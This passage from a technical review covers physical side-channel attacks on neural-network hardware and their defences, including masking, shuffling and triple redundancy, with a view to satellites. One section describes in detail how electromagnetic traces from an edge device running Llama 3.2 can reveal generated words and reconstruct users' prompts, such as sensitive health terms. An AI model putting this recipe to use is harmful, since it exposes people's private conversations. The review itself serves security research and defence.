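Even the greyscale version relies on the generous assumption that brighter pixels make the chip draw more power. Etim and colleagues consider it more realistic that power follows the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in a pixel's binary value. Brightness values of 127 and 128 look the same to a person, but in binary they are 01111111 and 10000000, so their Hamming weights are seven and one. An image made of Hamming weights therefore has sharp jumps where the original is smooth. The picture is poor, but an attacker can convert a public collection of photographs in the same way and train a classifier on them.

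The experiment used a simplified target, a single filter from a network's first layer. The team slowed it to 25 megahertz, amplified its power draw and took about a million sensor readings per image.

### From a trace to a word

Attacks on language models can also target the text the models read and write. In their 2025 study, Liu and colleagues ran a first test on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model on a Raspberry Pi 5. The length of the trace revealed how many tokens the model generated, and the emissions for two different tokens were statistically distinguishable. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) later identified the words themselves.

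They attacked Llama 3.2 1B on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, with a magnetic probe under the board. Before choosing each token, this model condenses the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state h. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result z contains a score for every token, and the model is more likely to choose a token with a higher score. The multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds and is easy to locate in the trace. Its emissions depend on h, which largely determines the next token.

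The simplest version of the attack identifies which word from a fixed list of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", appears in a prompt. The team recorded 2,415 traces for each word, using a prompt that asked the model to say "hello" followed by that word. They converted every trace into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and trained an image classifier on these images. It correctly identified the word from a single new trace 97.2% of the time. Classifiers trained on the unconverted traces were 5% to 7% accurate, compared with 2% for random guessing. With 250 profiling traces per word instead of about 1,700, the spectrogram classifier was still 89.0% accurate.

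This classifier always chooses one of its 50 words, even when the model outputs a word outside that set. Its confidence remained high on medical words it was not trained on, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence could still reveal that the conversation was about health.

To cover the whole vocabulary, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the hidden state from the spectrogram. They multiplied the estimate by W, which is public, and ranked all the tokens by score. To see how errors affect the ranking, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the rows of W are (1, 0) for "clinic", (0.8, 0.5) for "doctor" and (0, 1) for "ship".

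| Hidden state | Score for "clinic" | Score for "doctor" | Score for "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (0.9, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Estimate with a small error: (0.8, 0.3) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Estimate with a larger error: (0.7, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The right word still ranks first when the error is small, but a larger error puts a related word first, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. The real attack behaved in much the same way. When the model generated "clinic", which was not in the training set, the highest-ranked tokens included "doctor" and "patient".

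| Words tested | Correct token ranked first | Correct token in the top 100 | Median rank among 128,256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 profiled words | 94.3% | not given | 1 |
| 25 words not in the training set | 0% | 67.0% | 54 |

The 94.3% figure is closer to the fixed-list result than to success across the full vocabulary. With one prompt format, the same word always produces the same hidden state, so the network had only 50 hidden states to learn. The result for new words is a better guide to ordinary text. A median rank of 54 is far better than chance and can reveal the subject, but the attack never ranked the exact word in the top five.

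### From a word to the prompt

The hidden state also contains information about the prompt, because the model calculates that state from all the text so far. Since the model's weights are public, Alhalawani and colleagues could run about 2.7 million prompts through a copy and save the hidden states, without making any measurements. They trained another language model to reconstruct a prompt from its hidden state, then gave it hidden states estimated from traces.

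The reconstructed text included the exact keyword for 88.7% of 1,024 test prompts. One reconstructed prompt was a request to repeat "hello pregnancy" word for word, which the user had requested in different wording. In some failures, the keyword was cut short, as in "influen" for "influenza".

These prompts were unusually favourable to the attack because each one contained the word that the model was about to output, so recovering the keyword from the prompt was almost the same task as recovering the next token. The team's comparison of hidden states suggests that the next word affects them more than the rest of the prompt does. Two hidden states for the same word with different prompt formats had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for different words with the same format, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack could recover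 a question such as "Is there a ship in this image?" from the hidden state that produces "yes".

All the traces came from a processor with its clock fixed at 1,500 megahertz, and a signal from the board marked the start of the multiplication. The team expects a real attacker could find the right part of the trace by matching patterns and profile the device over several sessions to allow for changing conditions. They didn't test either method, and they leave graphics processors, which run faster and do more in parallel, to future work.

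### The equivalent secrets on a satellite

None of these experiments used a satellite, a flight board or satellite data, so their relevance to spacecraft is inferred from bench results. Imagery is the most obvious secret, but a blurred reconstruction might add little to what an attacker could buy, because anyone who knows a satellite's orbit can calculate roughly what it passes over, and other satellites may photograph the same place. The predicted class could be more valuable, because it would reveal what the operator's network found there, such as a ship that had left port by the time another satellite passed.

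The outline method seems best suited to pictures of another spacecraft against black sky. Even then, a real camera adds slight noise to dark pixels, so some bits would keep flipping in the background, unlike in the uniform background of an MNIST image.

An operator's targets of interest are also secret, and a satellite that accepts questions in plain English receives them in its prompts. YAM-9 ran Gemma 3, whose weights are public and so not worth stealing. Unless the operator had retrained the model, those weights would make its inputs easier to attack by giving an attacker both the matrix W and a way to generate training data. But the model ran on a Jetson graphics processor, and nobody has yet recovered words from one this way.

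Telemetry, the satellite's reports on its own condition, could leak when a language model summarises it, as Satlyt's onboard model does with error logs. On the ground, an attacker could profile a short list of words such as "battery" and "overheating". Recognising one of them in orbit might reveal a fault the operator wanted to keep secret.

An implant that could recognise classes or words itself would have very little data to send. A basic CubeSat can transmit 180 kilobytes in one pass, enough for 360,000 four-bit class labels. A raw trace of one Llama token has about 11 million samples and, at one byte per sample, would take more than 60 passes to send.

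## Masking and shuffling neural network computations

Constant-time code doesn't stop correlation attacks, because the chip still handles values that the attacker can predict. Masking mixes each value with fresh random numbers, so the attacker can no longer predict what the chip handles. Shuffling keeps the values the same but changes the order in which the chip handles them. Cryptographers developed both methods to protect encryption keys.

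### Splitting a value into random shares

Suppose a chip has to multiply an activation x of 50 by a known constant, 3. It first picks a random number r between 0 and 255 and calculates x − r modulo 256, which means that results wrap around after 255 like the hours on a clock. The two numbers are the shares of x. The chip multiplies each share by 3 separately and adds the results only at the end. Here are three runs:

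| Share r | Share 50 − r | 3 × r | 3 × (50 − r) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 33 | 51 | 99 | 150 |
| 200 | 106 | 88 | 62 | 150 |
| 131 | 175 | 137 | 13 | 150 |

The answer is always 150, but the numbers used to compute it change from run to run. Each share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 255, whatever x is, so measuring one share gives no information about x.

The method works because 3r + 3(x − r) = 3x. Addition splits in the same way, so a chip can compute a neuron's weighted sum on one set of shares and then on the other, adding the bias to only one of the two results. This roughly doubles the arithmetic and requires a fresh random number for each activation. A real chip also needs a larger modulus than 256, because a neuron's total is usually larger than its inputs.

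### Why ReLU and comparison cost more

A ReLU depends on the sign of the total, which neither share reveals on its own. In arithmetic modulo 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1. A total of −6 is therefore 250, which the chip might hold as shares of 100 and 150. A total of +6 might be held as 100 and 162. If the chip applied the ReLU to each share separately, it would keep the 100 and replace the other share with zero in both cases, giving 100 instead of the correct answers, 0 and 6.

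To find the sign without revealing the total, the chip has to add the shares in a masked form, one bit at a time. The hard part is the carry, which requires AND operations. Suppose the chip splits a bit a into random bits a₀ and a₁, where a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and ⊕ means "one or the other, but not both". It splits b in the same way. The masked AND is then

a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

Masking with two shares per bit turns one AND into four, and the order in which the circuit combines the results matters. If it combines a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ directly, it gets a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁), or a₀b, which exposes the secret bit b. The designer must mix in a fresh random bit first and make sure that it arrives in time, because even a brief glitch in the wiring can leak b. Comparing two output scores requires the same extra work, since the chip has to find the sign of their difference.

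### When the weight is the secret

Masking the activation alone makes the weight harder to recover. Suppose the weight is 3. An attacker who knows that the activation x is 50 but doesn't know the random mask r can't predict 3 × r, so a simple correlation attack on that product fails. But the chip still loads the unmasked weight from memory on every run, and an attacker might identify it there with a profiled attack.

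A designer can prevent this by splitting the weight too. The chip could hold the 3 as 90 and 169, which add up to 259, or 3 modulo 256. It must then multiply each share of the activation by each share of the weight. With activation shares of 200 and 106, the four products modulo 256 are 80, 8, 68 and 250, which again add up to 150 modulo 256. The first two products add up to 88, which is 200 times the true weight modulo 256, so the chip again has to add random numbers before it combines them. With three shares of each value, there are nine products.

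### From MaskedNet to a fully masked network

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019), presented at a conference in 2020, described the first masked neural network hardware. The design protects an FPGA circuit that classifies MNIST digits using a binary network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The circuit splits each pixel x into a random number r and x − r, but does not split the weights.

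Networks normally subtract without wrapping around, and this caused a leak that ciphers don't have. If a pixel's brightness x is 200 and r is a random number from 0 to 255, the share x − r is positive about 78% of the time. If x is 50, the share is positive only about 20% of the time. Its sign therefore reveals something about the pixel. Dubey and colleagues dealt with the sign bit by hiding instead of masking. They built gates that compute each result alongside its opposite, so the power draw stays nearly constant.

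They compared output scores with a neat rearrangement. If the shares of two scores are a₁ and a₂, and b₁ and b₂, the test a₁ + a₂ ≥ b₁ + b₂ is the same as

(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

The circuit can calculate each bracket without combining the two shares of any score. It then finds the sign with the same masked circuit it uses for the activation function.

A correlation attack succeeded after about 200 traces with the random number generator off, but failed even with 100,000 traces when it was on. With the generator on, a second-order attack, which combines information from both shares, succeeded after about 3,700 traces.

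A single masked bit illustrates how such an attack works. If the secret bit is 0, its two shares are either both 0 or both 1, so they contain either zero or two 1s. If the secret bit is 1, the shares always contain exactly one 1. The average number of 1s is the same in both cases, but the number varies only when the secret bit is 0. An attacker can detect this difference, as Dubey and colleagues did, by subtracting the average from each measurement and squaring the result. Squaring also magnifies the noise, so masking should help more on a noisy device than it did on their low-noise test board.

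The same group masked the whole computation, including the sign, in *BoMaNet* (2020). *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) extends that design. It again protects a binary network that classifies MNIST digits, this time with 1,010 neurons in each of three hidden layers. The hardware has only one adder, which it reuses for every sum.

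A masked 20-bit addition takes 100 clock cycles. The circuit starts the sums for 100 other neurons while it waits for each result, so the whole network takes only 3% longer. Without this overlap, it would run hundreds of times more slowly. Storing all the unfinished sums requires extra circuitry. With the first masked adder, the design needed 5.4 times as many lookup tables, the small blocks that make up an FPGA's logic. A faster adder reduced this to 4.7 times.

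The team used the same fixed-versus-random t-test that Kurian and colleagues applied to the Edge TPU. Across 2 million traces, the t-values for the version with the slower adder stayed within the usual limits of ±4.5, except at the start, when the circuit loads the unmasked pixels. The design protects the weights but not the image, which may be more sensitive than the weights on a satellite. Recording the traces took a week and produced about 28 terabytes of data. The team tested the version with the faster adder only on short stretches of the computation.

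Dubey and colleagues argue that neural networks may not need as much protection as ciphers. Mathematical attacks can extract similar networks with a few million queries and no physical measurements, so a defence that withstands a few million traces may be enough. They also tried a smaller masked gate that reduced the number of lookup tables by a factor of 2.7 but began to leak after about 270,000 traces. The argument is weaker if the attacker can't choose the inputs or see the outputs, as on a satellite that encrypts its results before sending them down, because mathematical extraction then fails and a side-channel attack may be the only way to extract the network.

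### A chip that protects weights and inputs

Maji and colleagues, who developed the timing attacks on microcontrollers, later built a masked chip, described in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022). The chip stores the weights in encrypted form and decrypts them with a masked circuit. It splits both weights and inputs into three shares. In this scheme, known as a threshold implementation, each output share depends on at most two of the three shares of any value, so no part of the circuit handles enough information to reconstruct the secret, even during a glitch.

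Unlike the two FPGA designs, the chip isn't limited to binary weights or to one fixed network. It is also small, with an area of 0.159 square millimetres. These are the costs Maji reports:

| | Unprotected | Masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiply-and-add step | 2.1 picojoules | 11.5 picojoules | 5.5 |
| Area, including memory | n/a | n/a | 1.64 |
| Time for 50 steps | n/a | n/a | 1.4 |
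| Traces before the t-test found a leak | About 1,200 | More than 2 million | n/a |

The area ratio is much lower than the FPGA designs' ratios, but they are not directly comparable because it includes the chip's memory, while theirs cover only logic. Masking enlarges the arithmetic circuits more than it does the memory, so including the memory lowers the ratio.

According to MIT News' *Toward a stronger defense of personal data*, the savings came partly from a function that skips some multiplication steps, which makes the network somewhat less accurate. The article describes protection against electromagnetic attacks as future work. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, a later paper on the chip, says in its abstract that the chip now has protection against both power and electromagnetic attacks. The abstract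 also mentions a defence against horizontal attacks, which combine many moments from a single trace and so suit an attacker who wants a secret image.

### Shuffling and random delays

If a neuron has seven multiplications and the chip performs them in a random order, any given multiplication happens first in only one trace out of seven. The other six traces contain something unrelated at that moment, so the correlation falls to about a seventh, and the number of traces the attacker needs rises by a factor of 7², or 49. An attack that took 300 traces would take about 14,700.

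The leak remains, however, because an attacker can add up the measurements at all seven moments in each trace. The sum always includes the right multiplication, along with the noise of the other six. If the noise is equal and independent at each moment, the attack needs only 7 times as many traces, or about 2,100.

Random delays have a similar effect. If the chip waits a random 0 to 9 clock cycles before a multiplication, the multiplication falls on any given cycle in one trace out of ten, and the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. But a delay moves everything after it by the same amount, so an attacker may be able to realign the traces by matching their shapes. Horvath and colleagues did this with millions of traces from the Jetson boards, whose timing varied even without a deliberate defence.

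Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, measured the effect of shuffling on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Their first layer had five neurons with seven inputs each. Without protection, correlation power analysis recovered a weight after a few hundred traces. With shuffling, it recovered only the weight's sign, even with 50,000 traces. This protection is stronger than the factor of 49 would suggest, perhaps because the other multiplications differ from one another and add variation. The team did not test the attack that adds up all seven moments, and they left other ways of processing the traces to future work.

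The shuffle can also leak information. The usual Fisher-Yates algorithm picks each position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. Earlier researchers recovered these numbers from the power draw of the division and put the traces back in order. Puškáč and colleagues mask the random number and replace the division with a series of doublings and subtractions. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer than an unprotected one and needed memory for two extra lists about as long as its largest layer.

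Dubey and colleagues added a simpler shuffle to masking. Their circuit computes a layer's neurons in the usual order but starts from a random one, a change that took only 16 more lookup tables. By the squaring rule, 1,024 possible starting points would multiply the number of traces an attack needs by about a million. An attacker who added up the measurements from all 1,024 moments would need only about 1,000 times as many traces as without shuffling. Since the order never changes, an attacker who found the starting neuron in a trace would also know when the chip computed all the others.

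Processors can also shuffle computations in hardware. An earlier design, ShuffleV, reorders instructions as they run, which makes programs 13.7% to 41.8% slower and the processor 22.7% larger. Narkthong and Xu (2025) designed PermuteV to avoid most of this slowdown by having the compiler mark the loops that are safe to reorder. It starts each loop at a random step and shuffles the steps in small blocks. For a loop of 16 steps, it might run steps 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on. They report that blocks of four to eight steps are enough to resist electromagnetic attacks and that the slowdown is negligible. They tested the processor on an FPGA using the multiply-and-add operation, not a full network.

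Shuffling works best on chips that perform few operations at once. If an accelerator performs all of a neuron's multiplications in the same clock cycle, there is no order to shuffle. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* recommends shuffling and masking mainly for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 multiplications at once. It recommends shuffling as the lower-overhead option and masking for uses that need provable security.

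### Recent protections and the attacks on them

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists masking, shuffling, balanced circuits, added noise and shielding as the main defences against power and electromagnetic attacks. Its table of overheads shows only whether each defence increases delay, power or area, so measured figures must come from individual studies.

MACPruning, a defence that Ding and colleagues presented in 2025, always processes the input image's important pixels and skips each of the others at random, for example half the time. The attacker then doesn't know when the chip uses a given weight, or which products are already in the running total. In theory, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially.

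Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, broke this defence on a Cortex-M4. Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so the team wrote its own version from the published description. The program branches on whether a pixel is important and whether to skip it, and each of the three outcomes leaves a different shape in the trace. The team used these shapes to work out which pixels the chip had processed. They then joined together the parts of each trace that dealt with important pixels and ran an ordinary correlation attack on the result:

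| Attack with 50,000 traces | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| MACPruning, ordinary correlation attack | 3 of 25 |
| MACPruning, traces sorted first | 24 of 25 |

The attack also recovered all ten of the less important weights it targeted, because the processor leaked each of them again during the next multiplication. The experiment assumed the attacker already knew the earlier weights in each neuron, so errors could not build up.

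Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches would not fix MACPruning. Skipping a multiplication will look different in a trace from performing it, however the program chooses between them. Replacing each skip with a dummy multiplication might hide the difference, but it would lose the time that skipping saves.

ModuloNET, a later masked design from Dubey's group, uses modular arithmetic throughout the network to reduce the overhead of masking. Puškáč and colleagues report that other researchers later broke it using power leakage caused by heat. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) concludes from the attacks on shuffling that the random number generator and the circuit that sets the shuffling order need the same protection as the model.

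None of these studies describes an attack on the Edge TPU defence from Kurian and colleagues, which switches at random between trained versions of each layer. The Edge TPU can't select a version while it runs, so for a convolution it computes every version and multiplies all the results but one by zero. Kurian and colleagues report that accuracy changes by less than 1%, while model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. Using eight versions, which brought most of the second layer below the test's limit, would therefore require roughly eight times the work in each protected convolution.

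The t-test for leakage compares averages. The average for the masked bit described earlier never changes, so the test would miss it unless the tester squared the measurements first. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) proposes the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions, and applies it to a shuffled network. Passing either test shows only that the test found no leak with that number of traces and that equipment.

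### What protection would cost on a satellite

No one has published a test of these designs on a satellite, but a rough calculation shows when their extra power use would matter. Sunlight in Earth orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. A 10-centimetre-square solar panel that converts 30% of it produces about 4 watts while facing the Sun. Three such panels, covering one long side of a three-cube CubeSat, would produce about 12 watts, or perhaps 8 on average, because a satellite in low orbit spends about a third of its time in shadow. The radio, the computer and everything else aboard share that power.

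A Jetson Orin Nano uses an extra 7 watts to generate text. If masking multiplied that by 5.5, as it did on Maji's chip, the Jetson would need an extra 38.5 watts, far more than such a CubeSat could supply continuously. With the same energy, the satellite could run the masked model less than a fifth as often as the unmasked one. Nobody has masked a neural network on a Jetson, so the real ratio could be quite different.

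The same ratio may hardly matter for a small network on a dedicated chip. MobileNet V1 needs about 569 million multiply-and-add steps per image, which would use 1.2 millijoules without masking and 6.5 millijoules with it at the energies Maji reports. At one image per second, masking would add about 5 milliwatts. Actual energy use would be higher because the network would probably not fit in the chip's own memory, and fetching weights from outside takes extra energy.

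A masked network may exceed an FPGA's logic capacity before it exceeds the power budget. The Zynq 7020, which several aerospace studies have used, has 53,200 lookup tables. The unprotected MaskedNet circuit needs 20,296 and would fit, but the masked one needs 55,508. The fully masked design from 2021 needs fewer than 10,000, but takes 2.94 million clock cycles per image instead of 7,248. At 24 megahertz, that is about 0.12 seconds per image, fast enough for a satellite that takes a picture every few seconds but too slow for one that processes video.

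Software shuffling is the least demanding of these protections. It lengthens running time by 4% to 10%, which increases energy use by the same percentage if the processor draws constant power. It also needs no new hardware, so an operator could add it to a satellite already in orbit with a software update, if the network runs on an ordinary processor and has time to spare.

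## Radiation protection by triple redundancy and its effect on leakage

Spacecraft designers often protect a circuit against radiation by building it three times. The extra copies handle the same secrets as the original, so they change what an attacker can measure.

### How radiation flips a bit and three copies correct it

When a proton or a heavier ion passes through a chip, it leaves a trail of electric charge in the silicon. If enough of this charge reaches a memory cell, it changes the cell's voltage and flips the stored bit. This is called a single-event upset. It doesn't damage the cell, which works normally once the chip writes a new value to it. A strike on the logic between memory cells causes a brief voltage pulse, which causes an error only if a register stores the result.

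Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority result. Suppose a register should contain 0110 and a particle changes one copy to 0111. For the last bit, the voting circuit receives 0, 0 and 1, so it outputs 0. For bits a, b and c, the voter computes

majority = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

The vote can go wrong only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in 1,000, that is about three in a million.

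Designers can triple anything from a single register to a whole computer. According to Gaisler's *Radiation Hardening Techniques*, a vote between registers usually removes an error after one clock cycle, while a faulty computer has to restart, leaving the system vulnerable until it is running again. The company considers hardened circuit elements generally more efficient than tripling a whole design.

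An FPGA needs further protection because its configuration memory defines the circuit. An upset there can change the circuit until the chip reloads the correct configuration, so designers combine TMR with scrubbing, which regularly rewrites this memory. Triplicated neural networks are rare. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found only one team, Sabogal and colleagues, that combined TMR with scrubbing, tested the accelerator in a particle beam and reported its failure rate.

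### Whether three copies triple the signal

Three identical copies flip the same bits at almost the same time, so the signal from a secret value should roughly triple. Whether this helps an attacker depends on what happens to the noise. A simple version of the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = A² / (B² + M²)

where A is the variation caused by the value the attacker wants, B the variation caused by everything else on the chip, and M the noise from the instruments and surroundings. Doubling the ratio roughly halves the number of traces a correlation attack needs.

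Suppose A is 1 and B is 4. M is 1 for a probe close to the chip and 40 for a distant sensor, whose own noise is large compared with the weak signal it receives.

| Part tripled | A | B | SNR, close probe | SNR, distant sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 0.059 | 0.0006 |
| Only the circuits that handle the secret | 3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.0056 |
| Only the other circuits | 1 | 12 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |
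| Everything | 3 | 12 | 0.062 | 0.0052 |

Triplicating every circuit raises the signal-to-noise ratio about eightfold at a distant sensor, but makes almost no difference at a close probe, where the noise from other circuits grows as much as the signal. Full triplication could therefore help an attacker on a neighbouring payload more than one at a test bench, although the attacker on the payload would still receive a much poorer signal.

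The calculation assumes that the other circuits behave identically in all three copies. Random noise that differs between copies grows only by a factor of √3, which would slightly favour the attacker.

### Reading a secret number from a single trace

*On the SCA Resistance of TMR-Protected Cryptographic Designs* (Kabin, Langendoerfer and Dyka, 2025) reports measurements of these effects on a Zynq 7020, the chip in the FINN experiment. The tested circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number of up to 233 bits, the main operation in elliptic-curve cryptography.

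The circuit processes one bit of the secret number at a time and takes 54 clock cycles for each. It uses different registers for a 0 and a 1, so its emissions differ slightly between the two. A large multiplier runs throughout the calculation. Its activity doesn't reveal the bit to this attack, so it partly hides the signal from the registers.

The team built the original circuit and four versions with different parts tripled. They held a probe beside a capacitor on the board and recorded one electromagnetic trace of each version, with the same input and probe position every time. They reduced each clock cycle to one number by adding the absolute values of its 1,000 samples. This gave 54 numbers for each secret bit, a set the paper calls a slot.

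The attacker doesn't know which slots belong to 0s and which to 1s, but can average all of them and compare each slot with the average. Here is the method for a four-bit secret, with invented measurements from two of the 54 clock cycles:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True secret | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Measurement in cycle 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7.75 |
| Guess from cycle 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
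| Measurement in cycle 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Guess from cycle 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

The attacker reads a measurement above the average as a 1 and one below it as a 0. This recovers the whole secret from cycle 1 but only half the bits from cycle 2, which is no better than guessing. The real attack produces 54 guesses at the full number, one per clock cycle. If a 0 produces the stronger emission, the attacker gets the right answer by reversing every bit.

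This attack needs only one trace, no second device and no knowledge of the input. These are important advantages because elliptic-curve signatures use a new secret number each time, so an attacker can't average repeated measurements. The results were:

| Version | FPGA lookup tables | Correct bits in the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,466 | 99.1% |
| Multiplier tripled | 12,285 | 79% |
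| Six main registers tripled | 6,790 | 100% |
| Multiplier and six registers tripled | 13,687 | Slightly more vulnerable than with only the multiplier tripled |
| Whole accelerator tripled | 22,705 | 99.5% |

At 99.1% accuracy, about two of the 233 bits are wrong. An attacker could correct them by trying every possible pair, about 27,000 in all. At 79% accuracy, about 49 bits are wrong, far too many to correct this way.

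Tripling the whole accelerator made the signal about three times as strong, but the attack's best guess improved by only about one bit. Kabin and colleagues expected this because every part's power draw grew in proportion. Tripling only the registers strengthened the signal, while tripling only the multiplier increased the noise.

By the simple calculation, tripling both parts should have returned the signal-to-noise ratio to about its original level, but the attack did only slightly better than when only the multiplier was tripled. One possible reason is that the multiplier more than tripled in size, from 2,417 lookup tables to 9,258. The team also did not triple the circuit that routes data between the registers, and that circuit may leak too.

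The evidence is strongest for the multiplier, where the best guess lost about 20 percentage points. The other differences amount to one or two bits in a single trace. For the registers, the improvement in most of the other guesses supports the result. But in the fully tripled version, some guesses improved and others got worse, which the team attributes to changes in signal delays or in the circuit's layout on the FPGA. Rebuilding the same version with a different layout might also change the results, but the team didn't test this.

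Other researchers can't easily check the data. Kabin and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that German export rules prevent them from publishing it, but they offer access to parts of it on request.

They advise designers to triple only the parts that produce noise. When a reviewer asked why a designer wouldn't simply add a noise generator, they answered that a generator also takes up space and has to produce noise that is hard to filter out, whereas a tripled multiplier also corrects radiation errors. But on a satellite, this advice could conflict with the purpose of TMR, because the version that leaked least left the six main registers unprotected, and a particle strike on one of them could corrupt the result.

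### Why earlier studies disagree

Most earlier research tested the cipher AES, and some of it found that error protection helps the attacker. In *Power Attacks Resistance of Cryptographic S-boxes with added Error Detection Circuits*, Regazzoni, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2007) simulated a small part of AES with and without a parity bit. This extra bit records whether a value contains an odd or even number of 1s, so the chip can detect a single flipped bit but not correct it. At one noise level, correlation power analysis found 35 of 256 "key bits" without parity and 51 with it. These are probably whole keys, because the team tested all 256 possible values of an 8-bit key. For the mobile-phone cipher Kasumi, adding parity raised the number from 63 to 87 of 128.

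Parity made no difference at very low noise, when the attack always worked, or at very high noise, when it always failed. In a follow-up, Regazzoni, Eisenbarth and colleagues (*Can knowledge regarding the presence of countermeasures against fault attacks...*, 2008) found that the correct key stood out after 160 traces without protection, 130 with one parity bit and 100 with two check bits. The check bits depend on the same data as the value they protect, so they strengthen the signal even if the attacker doesn't know they exist.

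Two later experiments on real FPGAs found the opposite for parity. According to the slides for *Assessing CPA Resistance of AES with Different Fault Tolerance Mechanisms* (Pahlevanzadeh, Dofe and Yu, 2016), parity made AES harder to attack. In *Influence of Fault-Tolerance Techniques on Power-Analysis Resistance of Cryptographic Design*, Říha, Miškovský and colleagues needed a median of 950 traces to attack the design with parity and 850 without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the parity checkers act as a noise generator. In the earlier simulations, the parity bit was in the register that the attack targeted, so it added to A. In Říha's circuit, the checkers were separate from that register and probably added mostly to B.

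Full copies of AES had little effect in either of two experiments from the Czech Technical University. Miškovský, Kubátová and Novotný, in *Influence of Passive Hardware Redundancy on Differential Power Analysis Resistance*, repeated their attack 50 times on each version, as did Říha and colleagues:

| Traces needed to recover the AES key | Miškovský and colleagues (average) | Říha and colleagues (median) |
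|---|---|---|
| One copy | 745 | 850 |
| Two copies | 742 | n/a |
| Three copies of the whole cipher | 719 | 812 |
| Three copies of the circuit for each round | n/a | 900 |

The drop from 745 to 719 is about what chance alone could produce, given how much results varied between repetitions. Miškovský and colleagues conclude that the stronger signal and the extra noise almost cancel out.

*Side-channel Power Analysis of Different Protection Schemes Against Fault Attacks on AES* (Luo, Fei and colleagues, 2014) reports that all six of its protection schemes increased leakage. Kabin and colleagues, however, report that the attack succeeded about as often on the version with duplicated components as on the original, because both signal and noise had doubled. Pahlevanzadeh and colleagues found that duplication helped the attacker. They duplicated individual parts of AES, which may have strengthened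 the signal more than the noise, as tripling only the registers did at IHP.

Triple redundancy can be harder to attack when the three copies have different internal structures. Almeida, Aksoy and colleagues (2021), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Triple Modular Redundancy Schemes*, simulated AES with three identical copies and with three differently built copies that gave the same answers. One of the different copies switched off idle parts of the circuit, and another had its registers in different places. The attack recovered eight bits of the key from the identical copies, though it needed more inputs than for a single copy. It failed on the different copies for all ten keys tested, even with 2,000 inputs.

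The three copies have different designs and produce different power traces, so two of them can act as noise for an attacker trying to read the third. This protection may be weaker against an attacker who knows all three designs and predicts their combined power draw. The simulations did not include noise from a real board and instruments, and that noise could change how much identical copies help or hinder an attack.

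### Using TMR and masking together

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) doesn't necessarily remove the protection that masking provides. In *Secure and dependable*, Miškovský, Kubátová and Novotný tested a masked version of PRESENT, a small cipher, on an FPGA. With 1 million traces, the same t-test that Kurian and colleagues used detected no leakage from either a single copy of the cipher or three copies.

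An alternative design with two copies did leak, because its comparison circuit handled unmasked results. The leak disappeared when the circuit compared the masked shares instead. A masked neural network would need the same precaution, since a voter that combines the shares before comparing them would expose the values that masking hides.

Combining masking with triple modular redundancy (TMR) multiplies their hardware overheads. The IHP accelerator needed 4.2 times as many lookup tables with full TMR as without it. At that ratio, the fully masked network from Dubey's group would grow from fewer than 10,000 tables to up to 42,000, which would fit on a Zynq 7020 but leave little room for anything else.

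### What this suggests for neural networks

Nobody appears to have measured the leakage of a tripled neural network. The experiments on ciphers suggest that the effect would depend on which parts the designer tripled. Many weight-recovery attacks target the accumulator. Tripling only the accumulators would resemble the register version at IHP and probably help the attacker. Tripling the whole accelerator would probably make little difference to an attacker with a close probe.

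TMR would not stop a timing attack either, because three identical copies take the same branches and finish together. An attacker trying to identify the architecture would see the same pattern of busy and idle periods, perhaps more clearly.

### Error-correcting memory

Many space systems protect memory with error-correcting codes, which store enough check bits to detect and repair an error. The closest evidence on their leakage comes from the simulations by Regazzoni and colleagues, which used check bits that could only detect errors. Those results suggest that reading a weight together with its check bits could reveal more than reading the weight alone. But no one seems to have published a measurement of this on a neural network.

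A memory cell can also leak information while its stored value stays the same. Transistors let a small current through even when they are off, and this current can depend on whether the cell stores a 0 or a 1. Naz and Shah (2023) designed a memory cell to resist both radiation upsets and attacks that measure this current. *A comprehensive review and side channel attack analysis on radiation-tolerant SRAM cells* calls for designers to consider the two problems together.

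### Leakage after radiation exposure

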